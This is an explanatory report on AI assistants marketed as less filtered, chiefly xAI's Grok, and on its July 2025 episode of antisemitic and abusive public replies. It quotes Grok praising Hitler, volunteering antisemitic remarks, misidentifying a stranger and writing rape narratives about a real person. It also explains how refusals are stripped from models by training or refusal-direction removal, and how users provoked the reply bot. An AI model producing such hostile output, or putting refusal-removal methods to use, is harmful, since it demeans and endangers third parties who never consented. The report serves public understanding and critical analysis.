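# AI assistants sold as less filtered, and their episodes of hostile output

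## What is a permissive assistant, and who sells one?

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Companies train the most widely used assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, to refuse some requests and to stay civil while handling the rest. Some users find this irritating, and a few companies market assistants to them as refusing less, swearing more, or joking about things the others avoid. The best known is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok posted public replies on the social network X that praised Hitler and attacked Jews.

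The Grok episode raised the broader question of whether companies competing for users will push one another to drop their limits on hostile content. Answering it requires distinguishing between products that differ a good deal, because sellers call them "uncensored", "spicy" and "unfiltered" almost interchangeably.

### Four terms

A *permissive assistant* is an AI assistant, or a mode of one, whose seller markets it as refusing less or speaking more offensively than its rivals. The definition depends on marketing rather than behaviour, so an assistant advertised as fearless counts even if it is cautious in practice, while producing slurs because of a fault does not make an assistant permissive. Grok qualified from the start because xAI promised in *Announcing Grok* (2023) that it would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems".

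*Hostile output* means text, speech or images that demean, threaten or sexually humiliate a person or group. Swearing alone does not count, nor does an explicit story about invented adults. A clear case is Bad Rudi, a cartoon red panda in the Grok app (some outlets spell the name Rudy). MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reports that the character gave a violent reply when TechCrunch reporter Amanda Silberling suggested they go to a synagogue.

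The *target* is the person or group that hostile output attacks. In Silberling's conversation, the target was Jews, not the reporter. The target usually isn't the person who asked for the insult, and so hasn't agreed to it.

A *content floor* is the minimum limit on hostile content that an assistant keeps in every mode, whatever the user asks for. In January 2026, X announced restrictions to stop Grok undressing images of real people, after users had spent weeks using it to strip the clothes from photographs of women and children (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Such a rule is a content floor if it holds in every mode and for paying customers too, but only a default if users can turn it off.

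### Where a company can set limits

A company has four places to put a limit, and they differ in how easily the limit comes off again.

The deepest limits come from training. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, a lot of it abusive, and at that stage it will continue an insult as readily as any other text. The company then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers, which teach it what to decline and what tone to take. Limits learned this way carry over to every product that uses the model. They are slow to change and never complete, because the model learns a tendency rather than a rule, and users can often get around them by phrasing a request oddly enough.

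The next layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model before any user message. Editing it takes almost no effort and affects every new conversation immediately. It can loosen a model's restrictions as easily as tighten them. MediaPost reported that xAI's instructions for Ani, an anime-style companion in the Grok app, described the character as "codependent" and "always a little horny" and directed it to "be explicit and initiate". Whether a model follows such instructions depends partly on its training, so the two layers can conflict.

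A selectable mode is a switch that the user can see. It usually just applies another system prompt, sometimes with a different voice or a looser filter. Grok's arrangements for children show how weak this kind of limit can be. According to *Grok and @grok on X*, by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, users who report being under 18 get the default chat, two children's voice modes and one companion, the amiable Good Rudi. Adults also get his alter ego, Bad Rudi. The nonprofit's reviewers found that in long conversations Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and let teenagers into erotic role-play. This behavior would be expected if the characters share a model and differ mainly in their instructions, although xAI's internal set-up may be more complicated.

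Last, a company can have a separate program, often a smaller model, check each answer or picture before the user sees it and block any that break the rules. This filter works no matter which mode or prompt produced the material. It catches nudity and known slurs fairly well but does worse with sarcasm, coded language and insults that depend on knowing who the target is. It also blocks some harmless material, and customers pay for a permissive assistant to avoid such blocking.

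So a company that wants a content floor in every mode has to build it into training or the final filter, or copy it into every mode's prompt, including those of modes it adds later. Age checks and paywalls are not part of any of the four layers. They control who can use a mode but don't change its output, and Common Sense Media noted that a user could get past Grok's age check by lying.

### Public replies and private chat

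People can use Grok in two ways. In the Grok app, a user talks to it one-on-one. On X, the @grok account is a public reply bot. Anyone can tag it beneath someone else's post and ask a question, and its answer appears in the thread. The same sentence can have a different effect there than in a one-on-one chat.

Unlike Bad Rudi, which insults users who have switched it on and can switch it off, @grok can insult strangers who never opted in. They may be reading the thread, possibly along with friends, an employer or a hostile crowd, and opt-ins and content warnings do nothing for them. The person prompting the bot can pick the target and has an audience to perform for. The bot also draws on the thread it is replying in, so a company that ships it has given strangers some influence over what appears under its own product's name.

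Grok's limits can also differ between X and its standalone app. On 9 January 2026, during the uproar over images of undressed people, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit pictures, while the app still made them for non-subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

Private chats can harm third parties, since a user can copy a picture or a tirade out of the app and send it to its target. But most private chats leave no public trace. Outsiders therefore know about Grok's hostility mostly from the reply bot, and a rival that operates only in private chat could behave worse for a long time before anyone noticed.

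### Grok and its modes

Musk founded xAI in March 2023. It took over X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026. The company has since renamed itself twice and now trades as SpaceX Super Intelligence. This report calls it xAI because that name is clearer and the company built most of the products below under it.

xAI announced Grok on 3 November 2023. Besides the promise about spicy questions, the announcement said that Grok had "a rebellious streak" and that people who hate humour should not use it. Musk added on X that it was "based & loves sarcasm". PYMNTS's *Musk Unveils ‘Spicy’ and ‘Rebellious’ AI Chatbot Grok* explained to its business readers that "based" is internet slang for being unapologetically oneself. Fortune (2023) noted the mild dig at competitors. xAI first released Grok to a limited group of users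 in the United States, then sold access through X's paid tiers before opening a free version in December 2024.

In its announcement, xAI named two limits. It wrote that it wanted to empower users of all political views "subject to the law", and that it would work on safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use. American law permits most insults, including racist ones, and the announcement did not commit xAI to any further limit on hostile output.

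Early demonstrations of Grok promoted two different selling points, access to information and rudeness. Musk shared a screenshot in which Grok gave instructions for making cocaine, and remarked that the information was already on the web. An X employee shared another in which Grok, asked for a vulgar answer on when to play Christmas music, made a crude remark about a candy cane to anyone who objected. Grok also had a "fun mode", billed as edgy, which Vice called "incredibly cringey" and xAI removed in December 2024. Grok's early jokes tended to be at other people's expense. Elizabeth Lopatto, reviewing the product for The Verge, observed that it was aggressive in tone but never toward the person asking.

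Later modes were more specialised. The voice assistant has a "sexy" setting and an "Unhinged" one, which gives it what Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* calls a combative personality. Common Sense Media (2026) also lists a "Conspiracy Mode". All of these modes change the assistant's manner more than the range of facts it will supply.

The companions arrived on 14 July 2025, days after the antisemitic posts. They are animated characters with voices, which users have to switch on in the settings. Musk announced them for paying subscribers, though Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* found them free in the iPhone app. Ani flirts and, in a "not safe for work" mode, undresses. Rudi tells bedtime stories, and his alternate personality, Bad Rudi, swears at and insults the user. Bad Rudi's hostile remarks also targeted others, as the synagogue conversation shows, and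 MediaPost reports that he referred to school bombings and violence against children, in an app that the App Store rated suitable for ages 12 and up. xAI toned the character down after complaints. By late February 2026, there were five companions, including two new ones, a man named Valentine and a second woman, Mika.

Grok Imagine, the image and video generator that xAI released at the end of July 2025, has a spicy mode that produces nudity and sexualised scenes. This reversed Grok's behaviour when it first gained image generation in August 2024. A journalist at The Verge then obtained pictures of named politicians, terrorism and drug use, and the only request Grok refused was for a naked woman. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the standard Musk offered for the newer tool in March 2026: "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine."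 This standard leaves out consent. American film ratings concern what appears on screen, and the actors have already agreed to appear, so the ratings don't cover pictures of a classmate or colleague who hasn't agreed.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June ahead of its share offering, gives the fullest official account of these modes. It names "Spicy" Imagine Mode and "Unhinged" Voice Mode among features designed to give "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", with the stated purpose of offering users more flexibility and control. SpaceX warns investors that because the modes may be "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings", they carry heightened risks, including explicit content, misinformation, nonconsensual imagery, infringement of intellectual property, and material that people could view as harassing,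 abusive or discriminatory. The company adds that the modes could bring enforcement action, put off users and advertisers, or limit where it can sell its products, and that new laws might force it to restrict or withdraw them.

How much weight this deserves is debatable. Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from its future shareholders, so they list every harm they can think of, and a harm's presence on the list is no evidence of how often it occurs. The product description is stronger evidence. SpaceX presented harshness as a design feature that it deliberately sells in contrast to a milder standard version, in a document where misstatements carry legal liability. That closely fits the definition of a permissive assistant.

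The contrast with a standard version also matters because xAI sells the same family of models to buyers who want none of this. SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026) announces a programme to install Grok in large businesses, with the consultancy Bain among the launch partners. The marketing may be shifting to suit these buyers. Hall (2026), in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, thought the company seemed to be repairing Grok's reputation. The next release, in September, came with "safety upgrades", according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). But a new model version doesn't necessarily remove a mode, and a business edition can be polite while Bad Rudi remains available in the consumer app.

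### Other sellers

Gab is a social network, run by Andrew Torba, that has long drawn users from the far right. In January 2024 it opened a collection of chatbots to the public and sold them as uncensored alternatives to assistants that Torba considered captured by liberals. Users could talk to a default assistant, Arya, or to dozens of characters, including Adolf Hitler. Gab's general position is to allow whatever American law protects, which leaves very little hostile output forbidden, though its rules for the social network prohibit pornography. "Uncensored" is a poor description of Arya, because Gab replaced other companies' steering with its own. In Arya's system prompt, which users extracted in 2024, Gab instructed it to treat accounts of the Holocaust as exaggerated and to adopt a list of other positions.

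The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees launched Venice in 2024. It appeals to different customers, those who dislike being watched as much as being refused. The company promises private, uncensored AI. It runs models that other developers released openly, including one tuned to refuse very little, and says it stores conversations in the user's browser, not on its own servers. A setting hides adult images by default, and paying users can turn it off. Venice's terms forbid illegal uses, but the company has limited means of detecting them if it keeps no record of conversations.

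Some developers release models that anyone can download and run, and advertise them to programmers, researchers and writers of role-play as uncensored or low-refusal. There are two common ways to make such a model. One is to remove refusals from the training examples, as Eric Hartford did for his Dolphin series, so that the model does not learn to refuse. In his documentation, Hartford advises anyone offering the model to the public to add their own safeguards. The other is to alter a finished model. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity, a pattern that appears when the model is about to refuse. Removing that pattern prevents most refusals and does little damage to the model's other abilities.

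The idea of a content floor barely applies to these downloadable models. Whoever runs the model writes the system prompt and decides whether there is a filter, so the only remaining safeguard is the model's training, which further training can undo. Some makers still try to set a floor. Nous Research built its Hermes 4 models, released in 2025, to refuse rarely. Its own refusal test covers 32 kinds of request, and it counts refusal as the right answer for three of them: harm to minors, exploitation and trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. Insulting or demeaning other people is not among the three.

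### Three promises under one label

These sellers make three separate promises: to refuse fewer factual questions, to supply sexual content to adults, and to allow insults. The table shows roughly which products advertise each one.

| Product | Fewer factual refusals | Sexual content for adults | Licence to insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok at launch, 2023 | Yes, the main pitch | No | Yes, as humour |
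| Grok's Unhinged voice mode | No | No | Yes |
| Bad Rudi | No | No | Yes, starting with the user |
| Ani | No | Yes | No |
| Grok Imagine's Spicy mode | No | Yes | No |
| Gab's chatbots | Yes | No | Yes |
| Venice | Yes | Yes, behind a setting | Left to the user |
| Uncensored downloads | Yes | Varies | Left to the user |

The distinction matters because the promises differ in whether they allow the assistant to demean people. A straight answer to an awkward question about drugs or crime statistics may carry other dangers, but it demeans nobody, and mainstream assistants have often been too quick to refuse such questions. Erotic fiction for an adult who asked for it has no target either. A licence to insult allows abuse of third parties unless it covers only insults aimed at the user. A company could therefore keep the first two promises in full and still set strict limits on hostile output,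 and evidence that customers want franker answers or adult material is not evidence that they want abuse of third parties.

In practice the promises overlap. Spicy mode promised sexual content, not humiliation, but its generator could produce both at once from a photograph of a real woman. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider (2025) that a company faces a more complex problem, with more grey areas, if it doesn't draw a hard line at unpleasant material. Pfefferkorn was talking about illegal sexual images, but the same difficulty applies to insults. Blocking all mockery of ethnic groups is crude but fairly reliable, whereas allowing edgy jokes and blocking hateful ones requires a judgement every time, at the scale of a social network and often against users who are trying to elicit the hateful ones.

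## What did Grok post in July 2025, and how did xAI respond?

On Tuesday 8 July 2025, Grok's public reply bot on X praised Hitler and insulted Jews for much of the day, in some cases because users were trying to make it do so. xAI had been changing the bot's instructions since the weekend, and the company and Musk later gave different explanations for the failure. Judging those explanations requires knowing which instructions were in effect at each hour and which posts users had asked for.

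### From Musk's complaints to the update of 7 July

Musk had long found Grok's political answers too liberal. In June, Grok replied to a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. The reply was accurate, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use as training material. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*, found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

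On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that people would notice a difference when they asked it questions. He did not say what had changed. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"* (Belanger, 2025) describes how users went looking for the difference, so many of the questions they asked Grok from then on were tests. By Sunday, TechCrunch had published *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025), and Daily Dot reports that people later found strange replies from as early as 5 July.

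At 7:01 pm Eastern time on Sunday, 6 July, xAI added several lines to Grok's system prompt. Outsiders could see them because xAI had been publishing its prompts since May, when an unauthorised edit led Grok to raise "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, xAI told Grok in one new line to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and in another to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". NPR reports that the second line required these claims to be "well substantiated". Most early reports blamed this second line, referred to here as the *published line*, for what followed. The Verge cautioned that xAI might also have made unpublished changes.

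At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July (2 am Tuesday Eastern time), some 31 hours after the published line was added, xAI updated software that feeds the reply bot. xAI later said the update had accidentally attached a second, older set of instructions that it had already retired. These *revived instructions* applied only to the reply bot, and the public did not learn of them until the company apologised. The bot was therefore running under both sets for much of 8 July, and some reports have since treated the two as one.

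The reply about Jewish executives came before the update, so the revived instructions cannot have caused it.

### The day of 8 July

xAI has written that it noticed "undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. It left the bot running until about 3:13 pm Pacific, when it disabled it, citing "increased abusive usage". If the company meant morning in California, at least three hours passed between the discovery and the shutdown.

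According to Czopek, around 6 pm Eastern, minutes before the shutdown, Grok called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism. At about 7 pm, the Grok account posted a statement in the company's voice, saying that xAI was removing "inappropriate posts" and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* noted that the company did not specify what it had put in place, though the wording suggests a filter on finished replies.

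Over the same hours, the account stopped posting in stages. Peters reports in *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise* that it was answering requests only with pictures, and NPR reports that the pictures later stopped too. Grok still replied in private chats. That Tuesday, xAI also deleted the published line from the system prompt, two days after adding it.

### Which posts had users asked for?

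Nearly all of the reply bot's posts answer users who tagged it, which is one reason press accounts appear to contradict each other. Taylor (2025), in *Musk's AI firm forced to delete posts*, wrote that the antisemitic comments came in response to user queries, while Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that some came without prompting. Both can be true, because a reply can contain hostility that the user didn't ask for. Here a post counts as *requested* if the user asked for hostile output or asked a question that plainly invited it, and as *volunteered* if the hostility went beyond anything in the question.

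The most widely reported exchange began with an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, probably a troll account, which had celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods and called white children "future fascists". A user showed Grok a screenshot of a woman and asked who she was. *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (PinkNews, 2025) reports that Grok gave the name, described what the account had posted, and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." The phrase comes from an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames, and nothing in the user's question prompted it.

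The identification was also wrong, or at least baseless, so the posts targeted a stranger as well as Jews in general. NPR found what looked like the same video in a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the flood, and judged that the woman in it had no connection to the account.

When users asked what the surname remark meant, Grok told them that people with names like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism, especially the anti-white variety", and added other stereotypes. These replies are better classed as volunteered. Although the users had brought the subject up again, they had asked only for an explanation, and Grok could have explained the meme without endorsing it.

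Grok's praise of Hitler came about differently, in reply to a leading question. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, noticed Grok's behaviour and posted with delight that "incredible things are happening". Beneath that post, a user asked Grok which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited "to deal with this problem". Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." When someone asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up, stripping them of their rights and sending them to camps. The first question doesn't name Hitler, but it is hard to see who else the user could have meant.

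Other users were blunter. One wanted a "Heil Hitler" for the hedgehogs, and Grok obliged, according to a screenshot described by The Ringer (2025). NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

The episode became known by the name "MechaHitler", a villain from the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. In *No Grok No*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz traced one well-known use of the name to a trick question in which the user asked Grok to choose between "MechaHitler" and "Gigajew". Grok chose "MechaHitler" and boasted of being "efficient, unyielding and engineered for maximum based output". Mowshowitz thought it was a stretch, "but only a bit", to say that Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler. Grok used the name in numerous other replies, but the prompts behind those are less well documented.

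The Hollywood thread, from before the update, shows how a conversation could move from one category into the other. One user had posted that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know", and another asked Grok what there was to know. Grok replied with a list of supposed propaganda in Hollywood, including "anti-white stereotypes", which nobody had mentioned. It did not yet mention Jews. A third user then asked whether a particular group was responsible, and Grok answered that Jewish executives dominate the big studios and that critics think this shapes what the studios make. The antisemitic part of the thread was requested, again by a leading question, but Grok's first answer had led up to it.

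Grok appears to have volunteered antisemitism in at least one further case. Historian Angus Johnston, quoted in TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025), said that in one of the most widely shared examples Grok started the antisemitism, in a thread with no earlier bigoted post, and kept going while several users objected. A larger group of posts is harder to classify as volunteered or prompted. The Decoder, drawing on NBC News, lists approving replies to antisemitic memes and Hitler emojis, and a rhyme about Jewish financiers and communists. Users supplied the bigotry in the memes, though they may not have asked Grok to agree with it.

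Grok published violent rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and prolific liberal commentator on X. NPR reports that other users had prompted Grok to write them. Stancil responded by inviting lawyers to sue X and find out why Grok had published them.

On 8 July, Grok also reportedly made sexual remarks about Linda Yaccarino, then the chief executive of X, but the prompts behind them are too poorly documented to classify. She resigned the next day. Many people connected the two events, but she did not cite the remarks as a reason, and TechCrunch noted reports that her departure had been months in the making.

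**Politicians in Poland and Turkey.** Some users noticed that Grok was also posting tirades in other languages. Musk Watch reports that Poland planned to complain to the European Commission about remarks on its prime minister, Donald Tusk, and that a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content over comments about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and religious values. Turkish authorities also objected to insults to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Musk Watch does not give the users' questions, so this report cannot classify these posts by how users prompted them.

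| Target | What Grok posted | Requested or volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Jews | Reply about Jewish executives in Hollywood | Requested, by leading question |
| Jews, and the woman pictured | "Every damn time" remark about the name Steinberg | Volunteered |
| Jews | Explanations of that remark | Mostly volunteered |
| Jews | Hitler as the man to "deal with" the problem | Requested, by leading question |
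| Jews | "Heil Hitler" for the hedgehogs; call for a second Holocaust | Requested |
| Jews | "MechaHitler" | Name requested in the known case, boast volunteered |
| Jews | Thread described by Johnston | Volunteered, by his account |
| Will Stancil | Rape narratives | Requested |
| Linda Yaccarino | Sexual remarks | Unclear |
| Donald Tusk | Insults | Unclear |
| Erdoğan and Atatürk | Insults | Unclear |

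This sorting relies mostly on screenshots, since xAI deleted many of the posts. Mowshowitz points out that users can hide instructions to Grok in text or images, so a reply that looks unprompted may not be. The sample is also skewed, because people shared the worst answers they could find or provoke, and nobody outside xAI knows what share of Grok's replies were hostile. In the same period, Grok still gave answers that far-right accounts would not have wanted, such as one that blamed Donald Trump's cuts to the National Weather Service for deaths.

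Still, only extensive hidden engineering could explain every remark Grok volunteered, and xAI has not claimed that there was any. The Steinberg remark followed an ordinary kind of question, and Grok later defended it in replies to several people.

### Musk's explanation and xAI's

During the episode, Grok also posted explanations for its behavior. One post attributed it to "Elon's recent tweaks", which it said had "dialed down the woke filters". Many outlets quoted this as a confession, but a language model can't reliably report how its makers have configured it. The Forward cautioned that such a reply might be only a guess at what a correct answer would look like.

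"Grok was too compliant to user prompts," Musk wrote on 9 July. "Too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially." He added that xAI was addressing the problem. He later described the cause as "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok into saying crazy things, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. A regression is a software fault that an update introduces or brings back. Both explanations blamed users for manipulating Grok, but the first also blamed the model's compliance, while the second blamed its instructions.

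xAI gave its full account early on Saturday 12 July, Eastern time, in a series of posts on the Grok account. It apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" and set out its findings in *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025). It wrote that the root cause was "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot". The update was active for 16 hours, which matches the interval between 11 pm and 3:13 pm. Deprecated code, which the company had retired but not removed, had made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI said the problem was "independent of the underlying language model" and that no other service using its models was affected.

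The company also published the revived instructions. Several are harmless, such as those telling the model not to promise users any action and to reply in the language of the post. Others set its tone, calling it a "maximally based and truth seeking AI", allowing it to make jokes when appropriate, and describing it as "extremely skeptical" and not blindly deferential to mainstream authority or media. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported in May that the first prompts xAI released also contained the words "extremely skeptical", so the revived instructions were probably similar to ones xAI had used openly a few weeks earlier.

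To find out which lines did the damage, xAI ran what engineers call ablations: they take out one part of a system at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. The company blamed three instructions:

- One told Grok that it tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- The second read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
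- The third told it to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating information already in the post.

According to xAI, these instructions led the bot to set aside its "core values" to engage the user. They also made it reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The instruction to match a post's tone was especially harmful because the bot prioritized fitting in with earlier posts over answering responsibly or declining to answer.

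The published line is not one of the three, and it does not appear anywhere in the revived set. xAI had nonetheless removed it on 8 July. The company may have suspected the line before the experiments implicated others, or may have wanted to hide it while reporters were quoting it. xAI's explanation does not mention the line.

The two accounts partly overlap. Like Musk, xAI described a bot that gave users too much of what they wanted, a similarity TechCrunch noted. But in his first statement Musk blamed Grok's general readiness to comply, which would be a result of training, whereas xAI said the model was not at fault and blamed instructions added by one faulty update. The two explanations imply different repairs, since a company can delete three lines of instructions in minutes but has to retrain a model to make it less compliant.

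Johnston objected to both explanations. If Grok began an antisemitic thread with no bigoted post before it, neither manipulation by users nor mimicry of their tone explains that thread. xAI could answer that the line about not being afraid to offend can take effect even when no one in the thread has posted anything bigoted. The next section takes up whether a few such sentences are enough to produce praise of Hitler, which is a question for experiment.

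### What changed after the apology

xAI said that it had deleted the revived instructions, rebuilt the system around the bot, re-run simulations of the threads that had gone wrong, and added monitoring and checks before release. It switched public replies back on as it posted the apology, as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported. Some users at once asked for MechaHitler back. Grok told one of them, in a reply that Engadget quotes, that it had been "a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated".

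xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, on a schedule it had set before the scandal. CBS News identifies the model behind the hostile posts as the earlier Grok 3. On 15 July xAI disclosed that Grok 4, when users asked for its surname, had searched the web and found the viral posts about MechaHitler. It had also searched for Musk's opinions when asked for its own. The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced the statement and linked to the edit, thought the most relevant change was a new instruction to rely on the model's own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok (Willison, 2025).

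The New York Times tracked xAI's prompts through the summer as part of a test of Grok's political answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the newspaper found that xAI gave Grok new instructions on 11 July, then on 15 July restored an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers. If so, the permission was absent for about a week.

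Other reports don't fully match this account. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found that the prompt xAI published after its apology already contained a version of the permission to make politically incorrect claims, with a stricter requirement for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The same prompt let Grok ignore a user who tried to force a partisan answer or a fixed format on a political question, which might have let it avoid choosing between "MechaHitler" and "Gigajew". After the mid-July changes, MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quoted the permission from Grok 4's prompt in its original wording, while BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that the company seemed to have removed it.

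The reports probably disagree partly because xAI used more than one prompt. The reply bot's prompt was separate from those of the models in the app, and the company was editing them every few days, so two reporters could check in the same week and accurately report opposite things. The date of 15 July is therefore well supported for the prompt that the Times tracked, but less so for Grok as a whole. The reports still show that, within about a week of deleting the permission, xAI was again telling at least one version of Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

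## Why did Grok turn antisemitic?

None of the instructions that xAI published or revived in July 2025 mentions Jews, Hitler or any ethnic group. xAI asked Grok to be blunt and to match users' tone, but it praised Hitler. This makes the episode harder to explain than the one in May, when Grok kept raising "white genocide". *Grok’s Antisemitic Rant Shows How Generative AI Can Be Weaponized* (Foulds, 2025) describes how researchers reproduced the May replies by adding an instruction on that subject, so Grok was probably following a similar instruction at the time.

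xAI, journalists and researchers have between them proposed five causes: the published line about political incorrectness, the revived instructions to offend and to mirror a thread's tone, extremist posts that the bot read in from X, users who set out to provoke it, and a model that xAI had already trained towards a certain voice. These can all be partly true. On the available evidence, the revived instructions did most of the damage on 8 July, partly by making the bot copy what it read on X. Provocation explains many of the worst posts but not the ones Grok volunteered, and the published line probably mattered less than early coverage assumed. The role of training is the most uncertain, because only xAI can examine the model.

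### What models learn about Jews

A system prompt can only bring out what a model can already write, and models learn to write from enormous collections of web text. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, estimated how much extremist writing one such collection contains. They randomly sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open set of about three trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), and had language models flag any text that met one of three published definitions of extremism. Another model then rechecked the flagged texts. With Gemma 4, the most cautious of the four models they tried, 217 documents, or about one in 900, were judged extremist in both checks.

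Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 of these texts closely and judged ten to be extremist, nine of them from the far right. Another six were hate speech without a wider extremist narrative, and the others included news reports and angry political writing. The method therefore mislabeled two thirds of this small sample, but it also misses an unknown number of extremist texts. Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that Dolma probably contains hundreds of thousands of extremist or hateful documents.

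xAI has not said in any detail what it trained Grok on. Dolma comes mostly from public scrapes of the web that most developers use, so Grok has very likely learned from much of the same material, and so have its rivals. Extremist training text can therefore explain why Grok was able to produce antisemitism, but not why Grok did so that week when ChatGPT did not. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025) rejects as too simple the view that Grok was just reflecting a hateful internet, along with Musk's view that it was too eager to please.

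An experiment on older models suggests how a request that names no new target can still lead to antisemitism. In *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2023) gave a model a short statement about one of 1,266 nationalities, ethnic groups and religions and asked for a more toxic version, then repeated the request with each answer. They let the model bring in other groups but suggested none. Google's PaLM 2 produced at least one toxic rewriting in 70,477 of 75,960 runs. It kept adding the same few targets, including women, immigrants and gay people, none of which the researchers had started with. Many outputs called for extermination, even though none of the opening statements mentioned violence. The researchers checked 10,484 outputs that mentioned the Holocaust and found that about 95 per cent misrepresented it, for instance by denying it or blaming it on Jews.

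The comparison with Grok is loose. Dutta and colleagues explicitly asked for toxic output, which xAI never did, and Jews were probably among their starting groups, so the experiment does not show that a model would target Jews first unprompted. Two of the tested models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, resisted the procedure. Companies can evidently train a model to resist such prompting, even when it has been trained on much the same web pages as the others.

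xAI's choice of words may have made antisemitism more likely in a less obvious way. Far-right writers commonly present prejudice as candour. OHPI's *When AI goes full Nazi*, from an Australian organisation that monitors online hate, describes "noticing" as one of their tactics: the writer claims only to observe a fact about a group, and so disclaims responsibility for the insult. Grok did this often. In one reply that WIRED's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) quotes, it wrote that "noticing isn't blaming; it's facts over feelings". On the web, someone who boasts of telling it like it is and of offending the politically correct is more likely than the average writer to go on in this vein. A language model picks its next words largely by what tends to follow the words before them. Nobody outside xAI has measured how strong the association is in Grok, so this remains a plausible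 guess.

### The "politically incorrect" line

If the published line was the main cause, the antisemitic posts should have begun after xAI added it on the evening of Sunday 6 July, stopped once xAI deleted it on Tuesday, and returned when xAI restored it.

The earliest replies do not fit well with the added line as the cause, because users found strange ones from 5 July, a day before xAI added it. WIRED dates the reply about Jewish executives to Sunday, the day of the edit. But xAI edited the prompt at 7:01 pm Eastern, and TechCrunch published its article about the reply that same day, so the reply probably came first. When Grok praised Hitler on Tuesday, the line had been in place for more than a day and the revived instructions for some hours.

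By Sunday, however, Grok was going along with claims that Jews control Hollywood. It used to answer that such claims drew on antisemitic myths, as Belanger noted, citing NBC News. The unspecified improvement that Musk announced on 4 July is a more likely cause of the weekend's replies than the published line, though the leading questions in the Hollywood thread also contributed.

The date the posts stopped is weak evidence that the permission caused them, because xAI deleted it and shut off the bot on the same day. There is stronger evidence from after xAI restored the permission on 15 July, in the prompt that the New York Times tracked. No outlet reported a comparable outbreak in the following weeks, though many journalists were watching Grok for one. The Decoder also found the permission in Grok 4's prompt in mid-July, after xAI had removed it from Grok 3's, but Grok 4 did not start praising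 Hitler in answer to ordinary questions.

This does not completely rule out the line as a cause. By then xAI had added checks on the bot's replies, and in one version of the prompt it asked for empirical evidence behind any politically incorrect claim. The line may also have combined with the revived instructions to make the bot's output worse on 8 July. But it was probably not enough to cause the episode by itself. Some commentators had doubted this explanation from the start, arguing that the same sentence would be unlikely to have that effect in a rival's system prompt.

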